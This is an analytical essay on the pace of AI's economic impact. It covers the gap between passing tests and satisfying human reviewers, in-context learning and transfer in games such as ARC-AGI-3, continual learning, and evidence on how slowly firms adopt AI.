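| Measure | Typical length for a person | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | Passing an automatic check | 50% |
| METR's open-source tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3 hours | Passing the maintainers' tests | 38% |
| The same tasks after human review | 1.3 hours | Ready to accept without changes | 0 of 15 |
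| OSWorld, best system | about 2 minutes | Completing the job on the computer | just over 40% |
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 11.5 hours | Work that a client would accept | 2.5% |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same model and tasks and differ only in the standard. The models' code often worked, but a project needed more than working code. Between the other rows, the type of work, its length and the standard all change at once, so the scores alone don't show how much each matters.

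Research is also difficult because someone has to decide what would count as a convincing answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on a research question. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this would happen, but they suggest that doing a study's engineering and reaching a sound conclusion are separate skills. The cases involve more recent models than METR's reviews, so better engineering ability had not by itself solved the problem.

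### What engineers can do about messy work

Someone who trusts tinkering can answer that engineers can remove much of this mess by writing down the missing context, building checks for the qualities that matter, and training models on less tidy tasks.

The best example of supplying context is the written guide that Sumner and Claude prepared for the port of Bun. A similar fix might work for METR's stdlib-js task, where a harness could tell the agent to look for existing functions and copy the documentation style of neighbouring files. Some agents need little more than a reminder. In another METR task, agents knew that a file explained how to use unfamiliar software, but usually guessed first and opened the file only after an error.

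Engineers can also turn some human standards into automatic checks. Ordinary software can enforce formatting rules, and a second model can look for duplicated code or poor documentation. These checks are less useful when people disagree about what is good. If maintainers reject about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects once accepted, a checking model has no single standard to learn.

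Training may help more than either decomposition or tinkering. METR suggests that models may be better at tasks with automatic scores because developers increasingly train them on such tasks. If so, the gap between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer partly reflects how developers have trained models so far. METR thinks developers could narrow this gap by having language models judge the qualities that a program can't score, provided those judgements are good enough to train on.

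The maintainers' reviews give this some support. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The next improvement, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet (on 61 of 95 tasks, compared with 63), but its code quality was substantially worse. This suggests that a model's code quality depends partly on its developer's choices, not only on the model's ability to solve the problem.

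But these improvements came from new models. They count against a permanent barrier, since models can evidently learn to do messy work, but they don't show that engineers could have made the older models good enough. A direct test would keep one model fixed, give it a guide to each project and a reviewer's comments, and measure how many more of its changes the maintainers accepted.

Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of Codex, its programming tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, one person's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These figures are rough because three AI models estimated the human times, and OpenAI's programmers are not typical users. But the changes had to fit into a real product, and the people who submitted them could supply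 context and correct mistakes as they worked.

That help takes time, so making a messy job well-defined can take more work than doing it. Epoch AI argues that a model that could do every one-second step could in principle do all the work in the economy, but the shorter the steps, the more effort goes into passing context between them. It also becomes hard to tell which step caused a bad result.

A written guide is most useful when many tasks need the same one, as the 1,448 files of Bun did. The lawyer sorting out the supplier contracts would need different facts for almost every decision, and she may not realise she knows some of them until a particular contract reminds her. She learned them by working at the company for years, and a model that starts each session afresh has no similar way to learn them.

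## Learning on the job and coping with unfamiliar work

A lawyer who joined the company last week would also lack the facts she needs to sort out its supplier contracts. She would make mistakes in her first month, hear about them from her manager and rarely repeat them. After a year she would be handling problems that nobody had trained her for. Many people who expect slow progress in AI think this ability to learn on the job is the main reason people are worth employing, and that language models have little of it. If they are right, better written guides can't make up for that, because a guide contains only what somebody has already noticed.

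### In-context learning, transfer and retraining

*In-context learning* is when a model learns from text in its input, such as a few solved examples or a manager's corrections. Its parameters stay the same, so it loses what it learned once that text is gone. *Retraining*, which includes fine-tuning, changes the parameters, so what the model learns lasts. But retraining usually takes many examples and a separate training run.

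*Transfer* means using what was learned in one kind of task to do well at a very different kind. A model trained only on supplier contracts would show a little transfer if it reviewed a lease well, and a great deal if the same training helped it run a warehouse.

If models learn well in context, an employer could explain a job once and correct the model as it works. If their skills transfer well, developers could train them on work for which data is easy to get and expect them to handle other kinds of work. If models are weak at both, someone has to collect data and train a model for each kind of work, which takes a lot of tedious effort.

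Narayanan expected something close to this last case. He told Cotra that models could learn to handle unusual situations without engineers writing code for each one, but would often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits how fast AI can progress. Cotra suggested that better transfer from areas where data is easy to collect might remove that limit.

### The positions of 2023

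In the *AI Timelines* dialogue, Cotra said that in-context learning seemed "pretty bad" and wasn't improving very much. She was unimpressed by the example people usually gave when they praised GPT-3 for it. The model saw a few English sentences with French translations and then translated another. GPT-3 already knew both languages, so it had learned only that the task was translation. GPT-4 could play some party games after having them explained, though it may have known them already, and she thought it was still well below people at learning this way.

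Cotra compared language models with humans, who evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah but can run a company with the same kind of brain. She saw nothing like this "savannah-to-boardroom" transfer in language models. She expected the first AI that could replace an OpenAI engineer to be more like a grizzly bear, which is born with instincts for catching salmon. It would code extremely well because its developers had trained it to, but it would be slow to learn anything very different.

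Cotra thought developers could partly make up for this. Training already gives models a lot of knowledge about human professions, so they have less to learn on the job, and an engineer can have an agent record lessons from each attempt and look them up later. But she expected problems wherever a model had to deal with something new, and thought fixing them would take larger models or more schlep. She took this as a reason to expect transformative AI later, but not as a reason to think AI would fall short of it.

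Erdil gave the same weakness much more weight, as one of his main reasons for thinking that AI might be unable to do most of the economy's work for decades. He was struck by reports that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe, a simple game whose full solution was probably in its training data. One reader replied with a game in which GPT-4 followed the rules without trouble. Another had spent about an hour trying to get it to play well and failed. Erdil admitted that the example was anecdotal, but he expected similar odd failures when companies tried to replace people in ordinary jobs.

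Kokotajlo found these arguments plausible in the abstract but less convincing when he thought about a particular job. GPT-4 was already good at coding, and he doubted that it was ten years away from doing an OpenAI engineer's work. He thought AI engineers could then speed up research on the remaining weaknesses, so transfer didn't have to improve first. He also expected tinkering to make up for the weaknesses in long-term memory and exploratory work that worried Newman.

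Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a prediction on which they clearly disagreed. Kokotajlo doesn't code but has many ideas for machine learning experiments. In comments collected by Habryka and colleagues, he said he thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to write and debug the code for most of these experiments, while he designed them and interpreted the results. By his account, Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years.

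Kokotajlo's guess now looks much closer, since agents did all the engineering in both of the 2026 research case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. But developers train models heavily on code, so even if Kokotajlo were clearly right, that would be compatible with Cotra's grizzly bear analogy and would be little evidence about transfer.

### Erdil's use of Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that computers are often good at things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking. The usual explanation is that human movement and perception evolved over a far longer period than the ability to do arithmetic.

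Erdil drew a further conclusion from this in a podcast recorded about a year and a half after the dialogue. He argued that if nearly everyone is about equally good at something, evolution has probably optimised it, so AI will have more trouble reaching human level, whereas evolution probably hasn't optimised abilities that vary enormously between people. Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, expected faster progress than Erdil did.

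His example of a skill with large differences was chess. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software to get from average club player to world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use. The average player's brain must therefore be very inefficient at chess, which suggests that evolution never optimised people for it.

Erdil thought that most jobs depend on skills of the other kind, such as carrying out a simple plan and changing it when circumstances change. These skills don't seem impressive because nearly everyone has them. Few people are paid to do mathematics, and automating it would leave hundreds of other bottlenecks in place. In programming competitions, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best within about five years, but he saw much slower progress in planning and acting. For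 example, Claude could probably have told a stuck player how to get through a cave in the video game Pokémon Red, because there are many guides online, but when it played the game itself, it took about 72 hours to get out of the cave.

Barnett had seen similar failures in Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser and sometimes got stuck in a loop on a page. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he considered these bugs that larger models or targeted training could fix. Developers had also made rapid progress in Go, StarCraft and mathematics once they found the right approach.

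Erdil presented his rule as a tendency with exceptions. It suggests which abilities will come late, but not how late. The Pokémon example is already out of date. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model beat a remake of the same game using only images of the screen. Because guides to the game are plentiful, this shows a model getting better at acting on what it knows, not necessarily at learning something new.

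### Patel's argument about continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, was more concerned with what happens over months of work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than 100 hours on AI tools for his podcast, meant to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs and still hired people, because a person would improve. He thought the lack of *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving through the work itself, limited AI's use in large companies more than cautious management did.

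Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Imagined differently, a teacher might send each student away after the first mistake and write instructions for the next student, who had never played. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He thought people who keep improving a prompt are teaching a model in much the same way.

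Models did learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few suggestions were bad, so he rewrote the paragraphs and told it what was wrong. Its later suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Claude Code summarises long sessions to avoid such losses, but Patel found that it sometimes undid an improvement they had made together because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where what workers learn is harder to put into text.

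He did not think fine-tuning was a good substitute either. His editors had improved by noticing small things about his audience and tastes, without needing a training exercise for each part of their work. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more data on office jobs. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person. After that he expected rapid change, because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

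In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do everything people can isn't close.

Training models in common skills can be worthwhile even if they become better at learning on the job. A developer has to teach a model Excel only once for every copy to know it, whereas each new employee has to learn it separately. Such training is much less useful for learning what one podcast's audience likes.

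The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less pessimistic than Patel. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he wrote that once he works out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. That is a fair answer for a job that stays the same, such as searching contracts for price clauses, but Patel was complaining about jobs in which the worker's idea of a good result keeps improving.

Some leading researchers shared the underlying worry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

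### The video game test

In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra had suggested a test for better learning. Developers would train an AI system on many video games, such as platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, then give it a type of game it had never seen, such as a first-person shooter. She asked Erdil what he would think if, in 2025, the system became decent at the new game after about an hour of play. He said he would probably move substantially towards her view, which meant a much earlier date for transformative AI. She said that very strong transfer would move her towards Kokotajlo's view.

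The result would depend on what the system had trained on and how well it had to play. When Kokotajlo described a future model that could play some games well on the first try, another participant replied that someone with Erdil's views should care a lot about whether it had practised on very similar games. *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, a prediction market based on Cotra's question, required human-level play after an hour, which is stricter than "decent".

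### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The closest large-scale version of this test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The games use no language or outside knowledge, so a model can't rely on having read a guide.

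Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and later levels combine earlier rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use to test models, and 55 that they keep for a competition. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs, and later levels count for more. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it.

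The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Although people can solve every game, OpenAI estimates from the public records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from the foundation's July announcement, *Claude Opus 5*.

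| Model | When reported | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at release (rescored) | March | semi-private | standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | semi-private | standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | public | standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | semi-private | standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | semi-private | standard | 62.7% |
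| GPT-6 Astra | September | semi-private | provider's | 99.9% |

### What the harness adds

The two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, differ because of what the model could remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long history so the model can continue.

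OpenAI had tried both settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its researchers saw that the standard harness kept the model's past moves and short notes but discarded its reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. With both settings on, the model's score on the public games almost tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text.

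For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard harness, it scored only 62.7% at the highest setting. It also scored higher in the standard harness at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%), possibly because the model put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness kept when private reasoning was off.

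The provider's harness gave Astra no hints about the games. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what a customer's agent could do. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for all of them. The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses, as TNW notes.

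Scores with the standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, and that rise must have come mainly from better models. The further rise to 99.9% came from engineering around one model, Astra. That engineering worked much less well with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 38.3% on the public games. Better memory helped both models, but it helped Astra far more.

### How far this meets the test of 2023

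Astra learned quickly from a small amount of experience. At its highest reasoning setting in the provider's harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Once the best models worked out a game's rules, they usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

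The replays also suggest that Astra worked out rules instead of trying moves at random. It recorded them in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as the order in which to lengthen and shorten moving parts. When ARC Prize let it write code in another harness, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others to handle combat and predict patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

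This goes a long way towards the in-context learning that Cotra found missing in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of transfer. In her example, everyone would know which types of game the system had trained on, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the score how different the semi-private games were from what Astra had trained on. Developers can learn what to expect from the 25 public games, and a reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge objected that AI companies beat such tests by building large sets of similar games to train on. The reader gave no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but such training would make the result less impressive.

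The games are also simpler than a first-person shooter, which involves fast decisions and opponents who react. In these games, nothing changes until the player moves, the same action always has the same effect, and there is a fixed goal to find. Human testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes.

Some commercial games come closer in this respect. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the training data probably included a good deal about the original.

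Astra probably meets the 2023 test's requirement to become decent at a game quickly, about a year later than the date Cotra proposed. The test also requires the type of game to be unfamiliar, and outsiders can't tell whether Astra meets that requirement because they can't inspect its training. Erdil would have good reason to shorten his forecast, but less reason than if a model trained only on platform games and visual novels had learned to play a shooter. ARC Prize calls the result progress towards generalisation and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

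### Memory in deployed agents

Astra still learns in context during a game, so what it learns lasts only as long as the harness keeps it. Retained reasoning and compaction make long sessions work better, which addresses part of Patel's complaint, but neither gives a model the experience of working somewhere for a year.

*The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, a blog post by an engineer who writes as ezyang, describes how people gain that experience. A senior engineer who joins a large company to lead a new project first reads code and documents, talks to colleagues, watches how they deal with emergencies and does small tasks. She can then judge what the project needs without being told. Crash reports, for example, are excessive for a private calculator but essential for some programs with many users.

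Someone could write all this context down for a model, but they would have to start again for every project. A prompt with instructions for finding the context would be more reusable, though the model would still need to talk to people to get some of it. Continual learning would avoid these problems, but a model still couldn't learn from releasing a feature until somebody had released it. ezyang therefore expects METR's time horizons to stop following their trend once tasks need more context than a harness can provide during the work.

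Companies are trying to make models learn after release. In his newsletter, Clark describes Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million to build models that learn from each organisation's own data. One of its methods, test-time training, updates a model while it is being used, and another has the model act as its own teacher and learn from its mistakes. The funding suggests that investors take the problem seriously, but the company has published few technical details, so there is little evidence yet that it has solved it. Patel expects that even if early versions work, reaching human level could take another five to ten years.

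Kokotajlo had imagined a less direct solution in 2023. In his scenario, an AI company would keep retraining its model on customers' tasks, so that the model could reliably do more each month. He later said the world had roughly reached this stage, a few months behind the scenario. Such retraining could teach a model things that many customers need. But a lawyer's knowledge of which suppliers her company should avoid annoying would be of little use to other customers, and her company might not want to share it.

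There is less evidence about work that takes weeks than about games that take minutes. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of predictions for the year, considers whether AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish. The agent would have to find a venue within the budget, negotiate with caterers and photographers, keep track of replies and revise the seating plan. The reviewer had not heard of a single wedding planned this way, despite the obvious demand, and expected agents' poor reliability and judgement to cause serious trouble in a project this large.

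The fact that one person hasn't heard of a case is weak evidence. The review also doesn't show whether the main obstacle is memory, judgement or the difficulty of dealing with so many people. A harness can easily store the guest list and the caterer's prices, but not the couple's unspoken wishes.

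## How firms take up the technology

Suppose engineers have built a tool that searches 2,000 supplier contracts, and it is good enough to sell. A company that buys it still has to have its security staff check where the tool sends the contracts and its lawyers decide who is responsible if it misses a clause. The company also has to train its staff and change how they prepare the budget.

Slow adoption is a third source of delay, besides the wait for a good enough model and the time engineers need to build a system around it. It affects when the economy changes, but not when AI *could* do most remote jobs, which was the main question in the 2023 dialogue. People who think models are already capable use slow adoption to explain why AI has had so little effect. Sceptics answer that firms wouldn't wait if the models were better.

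### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. That share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

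A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the shafts and belts in place, which brought only modest savings. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put the whole factory on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this often required a new building, and owners had little reason to pay for one while the old factory still made money.

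*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how this kind of reorganisation affects economic statistics. A firm that adopts a major new technology also spends time developing new procedures and skills, which the statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's procedures, so output falls to $9 million. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and produce $12 million. The statistics show a 10% fall followed by a 33% rise, although the firm employed the same people throughout and ended up 20% more productive than it began.

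Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* points out that productivity can also actually fall for a while because people are still learning. In either case, firms have to pay before they benefit, which limits how fast they can change. But a technology that never pays off would also start with costs and no benefits, so a weak early effect doesn't show that productivity will rise later.

### The dispute over slow adoption

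Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They think adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as language models, from the products that use it, their early adoption, and later changes in how people live and work. Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee equally fast progress at the next.

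In his discussion with Cotra, Narayanan predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happened inside AI companies, and that people's jobs would shift towards whatever AI couldn't yet do. Cotra replied that they were asking different questions. She said that when AI replaces the last job depends on the most cautious employers, such as those in medicine and law, but she was worried about the first place where AI had explosive effects, which might be an AI company's own research department.

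Cotra and Narayanan agreed on some evidence that would matter. She asked him to imagine records showing that AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that slow adoption is mostly an excuse people use to gloss over abilities that models lack. If models were really like human workers, he wrote, firms would find them easier to take on than people. A model could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm that had tested one copy of a model could start more. He also quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argued that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy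 immediately, so AI with the same abilities should too.

Patel put this argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei expected firms to adopt AI much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". Claude Code is easy to install, and developers at large companies have as much reason to use it as those at start-ups, yet start-ups adopt such tools many months earlier. A large company's legal and security departments have to approve the purchase. Its leaders have to understand why they should spend, say, $50 million, and then explain to their managers how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. Some companies were so keen that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

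Amodei also said there were obstacles besides adoption. He didn't think AI had reached human-level general intelligence, and he thought models' unreliable use of computer screens was holding back deployment. He thought it might take the industry one or two years to earn trillions of dollars once AI was as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center". He allowed that it could take up to five years but doubted it would take that long.

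Amodei has an interest in telling customers and investors that adoption will be fast. But Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two in advance, so he also has a strong reason not to overestimate its speed. He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore buys less than it would need if revenue kept growing at its recent rate.

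### How far the comparison with hiring holds

New employees face some of the same barriers as AI tools, and companies manage to hire people all the time.

| Barrier | New employee | AI system today |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files | Receives an account under existing rules | Often needs a new security review and new permissions |
| Learning the company's ways | Takes months, but keeps improving | Reads documents in minutes, but keeps only what its harness stores |
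| Fitting into procedures | Takes over an existing job | Does part of a job, so the firm has to rearrange the rest |
| Mistakes | Falls under familiar rules on supervision, insurance and dismissal | Leaves buyer and seller to agree who bears the loss |
| Proving its quality | May turn out worse than the interview suggested | Allows tests in advance, but every copy may share a fault |

The second and third rows support Patel. The lawyer's company wouldn't need to redesign its budget procedure for an AI system that could do her whole job, learn from her manager's complaints and ask colleagues for information it lacked. Firms do much of the reorganisation that looks like slow adoption because the model can do only some of the steps.

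The other rows support him less. An extremely capable system would still need permission to read confidential files, and a court would still have to decide who pays for its mistakes. Skilled immigrants can't always start work immediately either, since many need a work permit and doctors usually need a local licence. A firm that hires five people a year has little experience of adding 500 workers at once, whether people or copies of a model.

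Electrification suggests how both sides could be partly right. An AI worker that takes over an existing job is like the electric motor that replaced a steam engine and drove the same shafts. Firms might adopt it quickly, as Patel expects, and still take years to redesign themselves around it and get the largest gains. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* predicts gradual growth without pessimism about the models. It offers a guess that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which people would barely notice from one year to the next.

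### A company that set out to double its output

A company where management wants AI and puts no limit on spending should avoid most of the delays that Amodei described. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of one such company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of accepted *pull requests*. These are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

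The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target only in the tenth month.

Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time, but its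 true size remains uncertain.

The gradual rise could mean developers needed months to learn to use the tools, which would fit both the J-curve and the tinkering view. But better models came out during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, it seemed to matter as much as the real release dates.

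The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not appear to inflate the gain by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was about 44% in projects begun since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, as pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The company responded largely by shifting reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%.

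Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring. But this is weak evidence about slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, and He and colleagues had no records of failures that customers noticed. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so most firms should expect a smaller gain.

### More code but few more releases

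An accepted code change is not yet a product, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows software further towards its users. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matches each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

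| What the researchers counted | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The usual figures for AI's effect, a 180% rise in coding activity but only a 30% rise in releases, cover slightly different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that, by design, agents that work alone can't release software, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

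Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. The benefit of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage.

Suppose a single stage has this elasticity and both inputs count equally. If *X* is the code and *H* the human effort, each measured relative to its starting level, output is (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). With human effort unchanged, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The firm can raise output beyond that only by adding human effort or finding a way to automate it.

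The researchers chose the elasticity that best fits the shrinking gains in their data, so it is not independent proof that people cause the bottleneck. A count of releases would also miss the change if a team still published one release a month but put twice as much into each. Developers may not have released some of the new code yet, since autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026). The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

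The researchers also counted new applications in four online stores. The number rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four stores, and more of them had almost no users. Either many of the additional applications were poor, or people take time to discover good ones.

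The bottlenecks in these studies don't clearly support either explanation. If AI-written code were reliable enough, companies could safely skip much of the human review, so part of the delay comes from the models' limited ability, as Patel would expect. But a better coding model doesn't give customers more time to try new applications.

### Counting the firms that use AI

Surveys of how many firms use AI produce very different results because their respondents and questions differ. The US Census Bureau runs the most representative American survey. It sends questions to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every 12 weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026.

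Most American businesses are very small, so this figure is a poor measure of AI use where most people work. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the October data that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over six surveys. JBizNews (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the survey period from November 2025 to January 2026, or about 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

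Older Census figures are not comparable with current ones. Until November 2025, the survey question covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services, and it now covers any business function. Late in 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used data from the old question to report that adoption had levelled off and had fallen sharply at the largest firms. Reported use under the new question has risen steadily since, so the slowdown either ended quickly or was less serious than it looked.

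Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December to May, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The October figure is slightly above that range. The Federal Reserve (2026) also found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 matched what they had done by the end of June. This suggests that many firms introduce AI on a schedule they set months earlier, rather than as soon as a better model comes out.

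Other surveys find much wider use. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) instead counts payments in data from Ramp, which handles companies' spending and whose customers may be unusually open to new software. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in the bank's training programme.

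| Source | Period | What counts | Share of US firms surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, all firms | September–October 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census, 250 or more employees | to October 2026 | The same | 40.7% |
| NBER | November 2025–January 2026 | Any current use, according to an executive | 78% |
| St. Louis Fed | September 2026 | Paying for an AI product or service | over 50% |
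| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | Any use | 86% |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | AI fully integrated into core operations | 15% |

The last two rows come from the same owners, nearly all of whom had tried AI. Few had rebuilt their work around it, much like the factory owners who bought one electric motor and kept the shafts. The executives in the NBER survey also reported only small effects on jobs and productivity so far. These surveys don't show whether a firm uses AI lightly because it is slow to change or because the tools can't do more of its work.

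### What AI developers earn

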